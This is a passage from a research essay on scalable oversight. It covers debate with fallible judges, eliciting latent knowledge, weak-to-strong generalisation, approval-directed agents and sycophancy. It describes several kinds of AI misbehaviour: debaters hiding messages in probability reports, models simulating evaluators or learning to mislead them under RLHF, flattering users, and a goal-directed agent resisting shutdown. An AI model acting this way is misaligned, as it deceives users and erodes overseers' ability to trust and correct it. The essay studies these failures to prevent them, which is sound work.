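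In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed human error as an open problem, asking whether debate could work if the oracle answered some questions wrongly. Systematic human error also remains an open problem for prover-estimator debate.

Even a few wrong verdicts can do a lot of harm when the debaters are still learning what the judge accepts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, count the mistakes a learner makes over a series of debates. They construct problems on which the best learner makes, say, 10 mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner's number of mistakes is proportional to 10*k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from *k* errors, the number of mistakes eventually grows by only about one per error. These worst-case constructions rule out a general guarantee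 that a few wrong verdicts do little harm, but they don't show that typical debates are this fragile.

Zhang and colleagues treat the human as a checker who sometimes makes mistakes. A person questions an AI model's argument one detail at a time and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. Given a limit on how often a check passes a false claim, the protocol keeps the chance of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level. For some tasks, the limit comes from the structure of the problem. If a conference schedule violates any of its 50 requirements, checking one requirement at random will reveal a violation at least 2% of the time, regardless of the model's argument.

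Extra checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. The probabilities that each check goes right multiply, so 20 checks that each go right 95% of the time guarantee only a 36% chance of accepting a true claim. The protocol also can't supply the error limits, and it isn't clear where one would come from for a question like whether a study is methodologically sound.

### Hidden information in accurate reports

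Debaters can also exploit the tolerance. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) consider a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe might also try to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody has asked about the cause. It can do this by choosing which accurate evidence to present, and still reach the correct verdict.

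In the stochastic protocol, A can do the equivalent by raising every probability it reports by a small amount Δ if the hidden message is yes and lowering it by Δ if the message is no. The joint coin flips then produce slightly too many ones or zeros, which anyone reading the record can look for. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16*d*), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of its chance under the plan itself. The information in the record about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of rounds, until the record reveals a substantial share of the message. The proof assumes that the probabilities in the debate aren't too close to 0 or 1.

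The leak is slow with the protocol's constants. If *K* = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2400, so Δ² times the number of rounds reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. But any practical version would need a much wider tolerance to avoid collecting millions of verdicts. If it allowed shifts of 0.05, the product would reach 1 after 400 rounds.

As a partial remedy, the researchers let B object to a persistent drift as well as to a single bad report. The verifier averages the differences between A's probabilities and the human verdicts over a window of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, but a constant shift remains. A window of *W* rounds detects shifts of 1/(*d*√*W*) or more, so a window of 10,000 rounds detects shifts a hundred times smaller than a window of one. This requires more human verdicts, and the check covers only the strategy in the proof. A debater could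 still send the message by raising some probabilities and lowering others by a prearranged code, which could keep its average error near zero.

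## Does a model trained on human verdicts learn the truth or the evaluator?

The debaters in these protocols predict human verdicts because the rules reward them for it. Developers of question-answering models usually want true answers but may have only human answers to train on. A natural plan is to train the model on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it also answers harder questions truthfully.

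In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that training on human verdicts could produce two very different models. An honest reporter gives the answer it rates most probable, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer a person would give. If people are right about every training question, the two models give the same answers and so have the same loss. They differ only on questions that people get wrong, which the trainer has left out.

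### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes a camera's footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and say whether the outcome looks good. They can't follow the more complicated plans, so they have to judge those by the footage, and a convincing picture of the diamond placed in front of the camera would fool them.

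The predictor's calculations must reflect the trick in some way, or it couldn't predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions in English. They train the reporter on scenes that people can understand, then ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The table shows how the two kinds of reporter would answer in four scenes.

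| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator | Suitable for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robber gives up | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| The robber takes it behind a badly placed picture | The diamond, with the picture's edge visible | No | No | Yes |
| The robber takes it behind a perfect picture | The diamond | No | Yes | No, because people would label it wrongly |

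In the last scene, nearly everyone would endorse the claim that the diamond is still there, so *e* is close to 1 and *t* is close to 0. If the reporter is an evaluation simulator, questioning it reveals only what people could have concluded from the footage.

The two reporters use different parts of the predictor's work. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, while people think of places such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The honest reporter, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the direct translator, finds the points the diamond occupies and looks up which place contains those points. The simulator takes only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

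### Which one is easier to learn?

When two models fit the data equally well, the outcome depends on which one training finds more easily. Christiano gave two reasons to expect the simulator. One is that real training data contains mistakes. If people consistently misread scenes with glare on the lens, a simulator reproduces their wrong labels and an honest reporter doesn't, so the simulator has the lower loss.

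The other reason is that a model that predicts events in a world with people already has to predict what people say. A simulator can reuse that ability, while an honest reporter needs rules for translating everything the model has learned into human language. In Christiano's example, which uses invented figures, the model has a trillion bits of knowledge about the world. The honest reporter might need another 10,000 bits for translation rules, while the simulator might need only 1,000 more to pick out the human answer.

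A common reply is that reasoning to the answer may be simpler than predicting a person's answer. To simulate someone multiplying 17 by 24, a model has to do the multiplication and also represent the person doing it. If all the training answers are correct, representing the person is unnecessary. This is a good reason to doubt that a model would explicitly represent its evaluator. But a model could learn to reason about the footage as a person would, without representing anyone, and it would still report that the diamond is safe if the footage were perfectly faked.

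Current models also simulate people less well than the argument about reuse suggests. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had six language models predict how 391 people in the UK would change their opinions on three topics after reading Reddit comments. When the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no systematic bias. When the models had to supply the starting opinions too, all six did badly. They placed too many people in the neutral middle, changed opinions more often but by less than people did, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers about moral scenarios stop consistently matching people's when researchers reword the scenarios.

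These results are evidence against the idea that a model with general knowledge can automatically simulate people accurately. They are weaker evidence about a reporter trained on thousands of human answers, because fine-tuning on human votes often makes models much better at predicting those votes. A simulator also needs to predict only its evaluators' answers to the trainer's questions, which may be far easier than predicting how someone's opinions will change.

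### Three remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues looked for training methods that would favour the honest reporter, and rejected any method if they could describe a single plausible case in which it failed. This standard is demanding, because a method could fail in an invented case and still work on every model that anyone builds.

One remedy is to obtain correct labels for scenes that would fool an observer. A person operates the vault, deliberately deceives the people watching, and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only three others would see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer would give the wrong answer and score worse than an honest reporter.

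But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, but a network that learns by predicting footage might pick up facts more efficiently than any process that has to explain them to people. The operator might therefore still not understand some attacks.

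Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters. This should favour honesty, because a simulator needs a full model of how a person reasons, while an honest reporter only has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. But the translation can grow more complicated while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor represents a room as a set of solid objects, a short rule can count the people in it. If it represents the room as molecules, atoms or fields, the rule gets longer at each finer level of detail and could eventually be more complicated than the model of a person.

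Penalising computing time has a similar weakness, but Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising. The honest reporter can reuse what the predictor has already computed, whereas the simulator has to compute the person's conclusions separately. This could give the honest reporter a lasting advantage if the training scenes are hard enough for a person to interpret.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the vault example, offered prizes for ideas and received 197 proposals. One was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber takes one second to raise a picture of the diamond in the first of a series of thefts, and half as long in each later one. By the tenth theft, the picture goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. An honest reporter would answer every time that the diamond is gone, but a simulator would do so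 nine times and then answer that it is still there, although the scene has barely changed. A trainer could penalise that sudden switch.

The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes such a description but can reverse its meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly too, so the penalty might favour the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") gives counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, which cover about 90% of the submissions. Christiano had earlier estimated a 50% chance that there is a method that works even in the worst case.

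### Two theorems about evaluators

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. The arrows in these graphs show what affects what, what information the model has when it answers, and what determines its reward. The model has to answer a question about a variable *Y*, such as whether a piece of code is correct.

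An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of *Y*. It is honest if it is the value to which the model assigns the highest probability, given its observations. For example, a football referee might rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and the referee believes them, the offside call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two standards coincide for a sufficiently capable model whose observations determine the answer.

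The evaluator also gives a verdict on *Y*, and the model earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. For a yes-or-no question, an honest reporter answers yes when *t* is above 0.5, and an evaluation simulator answers yes when *e* is above 0.5.

In the main example, a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from the labels. The developers hope the model will later detect faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The two theorems deal with different kinds of training labels.

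If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1). A mistake is learnable when the best available guess about the verdict differs from the best available guess about the truth, so *e* and *t* lie on opposite sides of 0.5. An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the answer with the highest expected reward however its situation changes.

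An example shows how the proof works. Suppose a piece of code has a 30% chance of being correct, but looks so familiar that the engineer would approve it 90% of the time. Answering "correct" earns an average reward of 0.9, and answering "incorrect" earns 0.1. An agent that maximises its reward must answer "correct", even though it believes the code is probably incorrect. Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer knows the right answer but presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the honest answer, "incorrect", earns 0.66 on average and remains the better choice.

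Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. The proof compares an agent that aims to give the true answer with a simulator, which aims to give the evaluator's answer. Both earn the full reward on every training question, and they first disagree on a piece of code whose fault the engineer misses. If the training method doesn't favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the simulator. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, because both agents would match those too.

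### How much the theorems assume

No real model gives the best-rewarded answer in every situation, so Theorem 5.1 describes a limit that training might approach. If training stops early, or the network can't represent the engineer's blind spots, the network might score slightly worse than a perfect simulator but be more honest.

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. If developers have no reason to think that training favours honest agents over equally successful simulators, it follows almost immediately that they can't be certain of getting an honest one. The theorem doesn't give the probability of a bad result, which could be tiny or close to 1. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and developers can try to make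 them favour honesty by penalising complexity and computing time. The theorem wouldn't apply to a developer who had good evidence that training favours honesty, but a high training score couldn't provide that evidence.

The reward also depends only on what developers can observe, which normally excludes the model's beliefs. If they could read those beliefs from the model's internal activity, they could reward honest answers directly. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for practical work.

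A further assumption is that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables. In the vault example, the predictor would need a variable for the diamond's location. Christiano and colleagues consider it a central difficulty that the variables may not match. If nothing in the model's description of the world corresponds to a question, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. The assumption therefore makes honesty easier to define and achieve, so a training method that fails with it is unlikely to succeed without it.

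Friedl and colleagues also have the model assert one answer instead of reporting a probability. Asking for probabilities would make the conflict more common. Suppose *t* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.9. If asked for one answer, an honest reporter and a simulator would both say yes, so the evaluator's bias would do no harm. If the model reported a probability, a proper scoring rule applied to the evaluator's verdicts would reward 0.9 over the honest 0.6.

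### Which way do models generalise?

Whether training favours honest reporters is partly an empirical question. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano proposed testing it with a language model trained on a lot of French and English text. Trainers would teach the model to answer English questions about French grammar and the meanings of words, then test it on questions about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The model probably already has some information about tone, because tone helps to predict the next word. People who can't judge the answers about tone would still reject obviously irrelevant ones, so the model would have to give either truthful answers or convincing made-up ones. Bilingual speakers could check which it had given.

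Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. In the comments on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a sceptic put the chance of a negative result above 80%, arguing that training a model to give plausible answers produces plausible answers, whether or not they are correct. Christiano replied that stricter checks rule out more and more ways of bluffing, until answering truthfully may be the easiest way to pass. The sceptic expected many partly inaccurate ways of answering to pass the checks too.

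The vault example gives the sceptic some support. A human might notice that a reporter describes tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical scene where it is harder to see. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising such inconsistencies, but point out that a reporter could learn to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Success with French wouldn't settle the matter either, because the text that language models learn from contains many honest answers about French but none about facts that no human knows.

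In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that gives wrong answers still contains the right ones. They fine-tuned 96 models, each on one of 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name Bob appeared. For example, when a prompt with Bob's name asks about addition, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 31 + 12 = 53 and rejects the correct sum, 43.

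The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the hardest test, probes trained only on easy Alice questions had to find the correct answers to hard Bob questions. The researchers measured the chance that a probe would score a random true item above a random false one. This averaged 0.53 for probes trained on Bob's wrong answers and 0.87 for probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The best method closed 75% of the gap between those two averages, which puts it at about 0.79. A separate detector, fitted only to easy Alice questions, distinguished hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones with a score of 0.95.

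A model can give an evaluator's wrong answer and still contain the right one in a form that a probe can read. But these models were trained on both correct and wrong labels, with a name that showed which to use. A model trained only on labels from mistaken evaluators would have no equivalent of Alice, the name that signalled correct labels. The probes also needed trustworthy examples. Two methods that searched all the questions for a consistent true-or-false pattern, using correct labels only to decide which side was "true", closed just 15% and 36% of the gap.

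Weak-to-strong experiments come closer to Christiano's problem, because all of a capable model's new labels come from a less capable supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original result, which Burns and colleagues published in 2023. A GPT-4-level model, trained only on labels from a GPT-2-level model, recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. A perfect simulator of the supervisor would have copied all its errors and recovered none of the gap.

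Later research connects this success to errors that the stronger model doesn't learn. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites a theoretical account in which the student beats its supervisor when it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. Other explanations rely on stopping training before the student has fully learned those mistakes. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. Suppose one supervisor is wrong 10% of the time because it always prefers longer answers, and another is wrong 15% of the time in no pattern. A student could easily learn the preference for length and copy all of the first supervisor's mistakes, but it might average out most of the second's.

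This agrees with Theorem 5.1, in which learnable mistakes turn a capable agent into a simulator. It also makes systematic bias the more worrying case. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that weak supervisors and their data often have systematic biases, for instance towards particular demographic groups, and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students still perform worse than models trained on true labels. When conditions differ from those in training, confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's learning.

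What the student learns also depends heavily on what it already knows. Weak-to-strong methods usually assume that a strong model already has the relevant knowledge and that the labels only need to bring it out. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses the importance of finding out whether the model knows the correct answer. If it doesn't, it has nothing better to rely on than the supervisor's label.

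The supervisor in the experiment by Burns and colleagues was a small AI model, and human mistakes may be easier to copy than that model's. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text by people who hold popular misconceptions, so they have had many chances to learn, for example, who believes in learning styles and why. If models get better at predicting people, they will be able to learn more human mistakes, and trainers will be less able to rely on student models to filter those mistakes out.

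### When simulating the evaluator is the right behaviour

An evaluation simulator is a failure only if the developer wanted the truth. If a model estimates that 95% of viewers would say the diamond is safe, and 95% of them do, its estimate is correct whether or not the diamond is there. A model meant to predict verdicts should also learn the evaluators' predictable mistakes.

An endorsement predictor can also train on scenes where *e* and *t* differ, since a developer can record what people say about a theft that none of them can detect. It needs those scenes because Christiano's ambiguity also applies in reverse. A model trained only on scenes that people interpret correctly might learn to report the truth, and then badly underestimate how many viewers a perfect picture would fool.

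The error occurs when someone reads the model's output as a statement about the diamond. A guard who sees "95%" next to "diamond secure" might decide not to open the vault, even though the model would give the same figure if a robber had replaced the diamond with a perfect picture.

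## What happens when a system chooses outputs by predicted endorsement?

Predicting that 95% of viewers will think the diamond is safe does not endanger the diamond. But a system that chooses its actions to raise that percentage might put a fake picture of the diamond in front of the camera. In 2014, Christiano nevertheless proposed an agent that would choose every action by predicted endorsement, and argued that it could be safer than an agent that pursues a goal.

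### The case for approval-directed agents

The agent takes the action it expects its human overseer to rate most highly after careful thought. A goal-directed agent would instead take whichever action best brings about some future outcome.

Arthur has no long-term goal of its own. An agent that runs a company's accounts with the goal of maximising profit has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't earn profit while it is off. Arthur wouldn't try to stop anyone from doing so if it expected Hugh to rate that badly. It could still work on a long project, but only by taking steps that Hugh would rate highly. It would also help Hugh redesign it or appoint a better overseer if he approved of the change.

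Christiano also expected mistakes to stay small. If Hugh were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do careless work, which someone would soon notice, rather than vigorously pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. Even a crude model of a person is enough to predict that he wouldn't approve of an action that kills him. With many slightly wrong models of Hugh, Arthur would still ask him what he wants, and his answers would help correct the model.

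Arthur shouldn't lie either if Hugh disapproves of lies, but this depends on what the imagined Hugh knows. If he knows the accounts don't balance, he will give a low rating to telling him that they do. If he sees only the reassuring message, he might rate it highly. The proposal therefore requires the imagined Hugh to understand the situation he is judging.

Hugh must also use the rating scale sensibly. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Suppose Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and a detour 0.995 (these figures are invented). Arthur then takes the detour, because its rating of 0.995 is higher than the expected 0.99 for driving across.

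The main drawback is that an action must look good to both Arthur, the agent, and Hugh, its overseer. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh considers good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano's answer was to improve the overseer along with the agent. Hugh could use other AI systems, delegate to engineers he trusts, or spend days on a decision that took Arthur seconds. He would have to stay capable enough to follow Arthur's reasoning, but he wouldn't have to match its ability.

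### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky doubted that the mistakes would stay small, because a model of Hugh might predict that he approves of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and recommend something irreversible. Christiano replied that this would be an obviously bad prediction, since people rarely endorse actions that leave them dead. His reply is convincing for actions that people normally consider, but weaker for a system that searches through a vast number of strange actions, because a single badly overrated action is enough to cause harm.

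Goals might also reappear inside Arthur if it plans ahead to predict Hugh's ratings well. Christiano suggested that Arthur could choose its reasoning steps by predicted rating too. It then wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. Critics answered that this only moves the problem from actions to reasoning, since Hugh can misjudge a reasoning step as easily as an action. Some steps must also follow fixed rules, because a computer can't consult a model of Hugh before every elementary operation.

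In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the central idea but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training methods that Christiano proposed for it. Drawing on a 2018 discussion by Abram Demski, Byrnes stresses that the timing of the evaluation matters. An agent that maximises the rating it will eventually receive can gain by deceiving Hugh, but a plan to deceive him gets a low score if today's Hugh rates it.

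Byrnes sees two obstacles to building such an agent. First, people consider several plans a second, so a useful AI workforce would need billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned model of Hugh would have to provide them, and it might mispredict what he would say. Second, even a perfect model would be limited by what Hugh knows. An agent inventing futuristic nanotechnology might consider plans that he couldn't understand, let alone rate.

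Human pride offers some hope that the arrangement is possible. Byrnes imagines Alex, who admires an honest person and takes pride in being honest too. Alex would love that person's praise, but immediately dislikes the thought of winning it by a trick, because Alex imagines how the person would react to the plan. Byrnes concedes that Alex might still use the trick if other motives were stronger.

In the comments, one reader suggested that people might be honest in this way partly because they fear the consequences of being found out. Byrnes believes that some people live up to their self-image even when they are confident nobody will ever know. Another reader pointed out that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes has no solution to this and presents the analogy as a clue about how motivation works. Pride shows that a capable mind can have such a motive,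 but it gives little reason to think the motive would survive intense training for high ratings.

### Why choosing magnifies errors

Searching for highly rated outputs causes problems even when the system has no plans or motives. Suppose a model drafts several answers to a hard question and submits the one with the highest predicted endorsement. Suppose also that 40% of its drafts are correct, 55% contain an error that most evaluators notice, and 5% contain an error that most evaluators miss. Evaluators endorse 90% of the correct drafts, 20% of the visibly wrong ones and 95% of the subtly wrong ones. The subtly wrong drafts are endorsed most often because they omit awkward qualifications that a correct answer needs.

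Suppose also that the predictor's estimates of these rates are exact. The system will then submit a subtly wrong draft whenever it has one. The probability that none of its *n* drafts is subtly wrong is 0.95ⁿ, and the probability that all of them are visibly wrong is 0.55ⁿ. It therefore submits a correct answer with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.55ⁿ.

| Number of drafts | Chance that an evaluator endorses the submitted answer | Chance that it is correct | Chance that it is subtly wrong |
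|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 72% | 19% |
| 16 | 93% | 44% | 56% |
| 64 | 95% | 4% | 96% |

A little selection for predicted endorsement improves accuracy because it removes the visibly wrong drafts. Further selection keeps raising endorsement while accuracy falls sharply, so a developer who tracked only endorsement would see steady improvement.

The collapse happens because evaluators rate the subtly wrong drafts slightly above the correct ones. If they endorsed only 85% of the subtly wrong drafts, the system would submit a correct draft whenever it had one, and with 16 drafts it would be right more than 99.9% of the time. So evaluators can make many mistakes without doing much harm, as long as correct answers get the highest ratings.

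An imperfect predictor will also usually overrate the output it ranks first, because being overrated helps an output reach the top. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts whose endorsement probabilities average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the predictor's errors average zero with the same standard deviation. The highest prediction will typically be about 0.85, but the draft that receives it will have an endorsement probability of only about 0.68. Bidders at auctions face a similar problem, the winner's curse, because the person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

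A developer can correct for this by moving extreme predictions towards the average, but only if new drafts resemble the ones used to work out the correction. Training a model to maximise predicted endorsement changes the drafts it writes, and may lead it to write kinds of answer that were not in the predictor's training data.

A model that only reports its predictions avoids these effects. If it lists the predicted endorsement of every draft, subtly wrong drafts still make up 5% of the list, and the predictor's errors average out. A reader could still mistake a predicted endorsement of 0.95 for the probability that a draft is correct.

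### Flattering the user

A system can win endorsement by agreeing with what a user has already said, or by making errors that evaluators miss. An evaluator who doesn't share the user's opinion can often recognise the flattery, but might be just as likely as the user to miss a subtle error.

Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants. Their work is one source of the theory that human preferences reward agreement, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026).

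A public example is the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, its standard tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. It later added one and committed to blocking releases over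 such problems even when users' reactions were positive.

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't establish how much the clicks contributed. But the company had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. If users like flattery, basing the release decision on their approval can't correct for flattery the model learned in training.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people like sycophantic responses. The study first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. One dataset contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The study used only posts whose writers the community had blamed, but the models affirmed those writers' actions in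 51% of cases.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a written scenario. Telling people that a response came from an AI system made no significant difference.

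Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. An accurate predictor of their ratings would therefore give higher scores to the responses that made them more certain and less conciliatory. The sycophantic responses may have had this effect because they were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The experiments measured people's intentions, so the effect on their later behaviour could be smaller.

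*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) argues that commercial developers have little incentive to remove sycophancy completely, because it keeps users engaged. OpenAI's reversal suggests there is at least some limit to how much flattery a company will accept.

### How strongly do preferences reward agreement?

People's preference for agreement may be weaker than these cases suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took three datasets in which people had compared chatbot responses and used an AI grader to measure how much each response validated the user. When one response was more validating than the other, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which gathered judgments in five countries.

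Validation is often appropriate because users are often right, and the preference for it was frequently strongest when they were. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more validating response had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values, so the difference may depend on who is judging and what they think their task is.

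Training can amplify even a small bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with rewards from an AI judge that followed written criteria. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to favour flattery, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, one set of criteria rewarded it and another rewarded its opposite. The social harmony criteria favoured responses that avoided contentious corrections, even if the user had the facts wrong.

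After 10 training steps, models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately only 0.3 percentage points more often than models rewarded for the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%) and was in the same direction for all 20 values. Randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that training can amplify a bias in a judge's criteria, but it provides little evidence about how often developers' criteria contain one.

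Information about the user had a larger effect. The researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message from that user that invited unwarranted agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Giving a model more information about its evaluator can therefore make it more sycophantic without further training.

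*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families to find when in training sycophancy appears. Versions without assistant training rarely abandoned a stated answer because a user objected, but every version with it did. When the user suggested a different answer, most of the assistant-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This links the behaviour to assistant training in general, which also includes imitating example responses, so predicted endorsement may not be the only cause.

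### Countermeasures against flattery

Developers can try to reduce sycophancy by changing the data, the context or the instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting preferences from more representative groups and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where users need correction. They also suggest withholding user profiles when a question calls for a factual correction. *SyPS* (2026) presents models with the same social situation in different wordings. Emotional pressure and requests for validation tended to increase sycophancy, while instructions against it and prompts that reframed the situation tended to reduce it.

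A crude remedy for sycophancy can make a model reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that countermeasures should preserve a model's ability to change its mind. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose for a medicine and a nurse points out the correct one. A model that has learned never to yield to objections would reject the nurse's correction, yet it would pass a test made up entirely of mistaken objections. A fair test therefore needs both correct and mistaken objections.

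### Errors that evaluators miss

Removing the user's opinion doesn't help when the evaluator can't see the mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback (RLHF) makes such mistakes more common. One language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained both to maximise rewards that imitated human judgments. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

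Training barely improved correctness, but approval rose in all three versions of the experiment. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
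| Stories, human verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer checking programs the model wrote after training than before, so careless checking doesn't explain the results for programs. A probe had almost perfectly detected faults planted in another model, but it did no better than chance at detecting this model's errors.

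Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up caused much of the effect. The training software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text, so the model had little chance of finding the right answer. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

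The researchers repeated the version based on general chatbot preferences, this time with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. They had too little computing power to test the other versions and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

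*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that popular training software often shortens texts. They say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long document, and they still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended.

Both sides could be partly right. Evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, which is good evidence that a model can become more convincing when neither it nor its reward has access to the truth. The study is weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. With the full stories available, answering correctly was apparently a good way to earn a high reward, much as correct drafts are chosen in the invented example when evaluators rate them highest. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates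 an incentive to mislead.

### Does a predictor stay accurate under optimisation?

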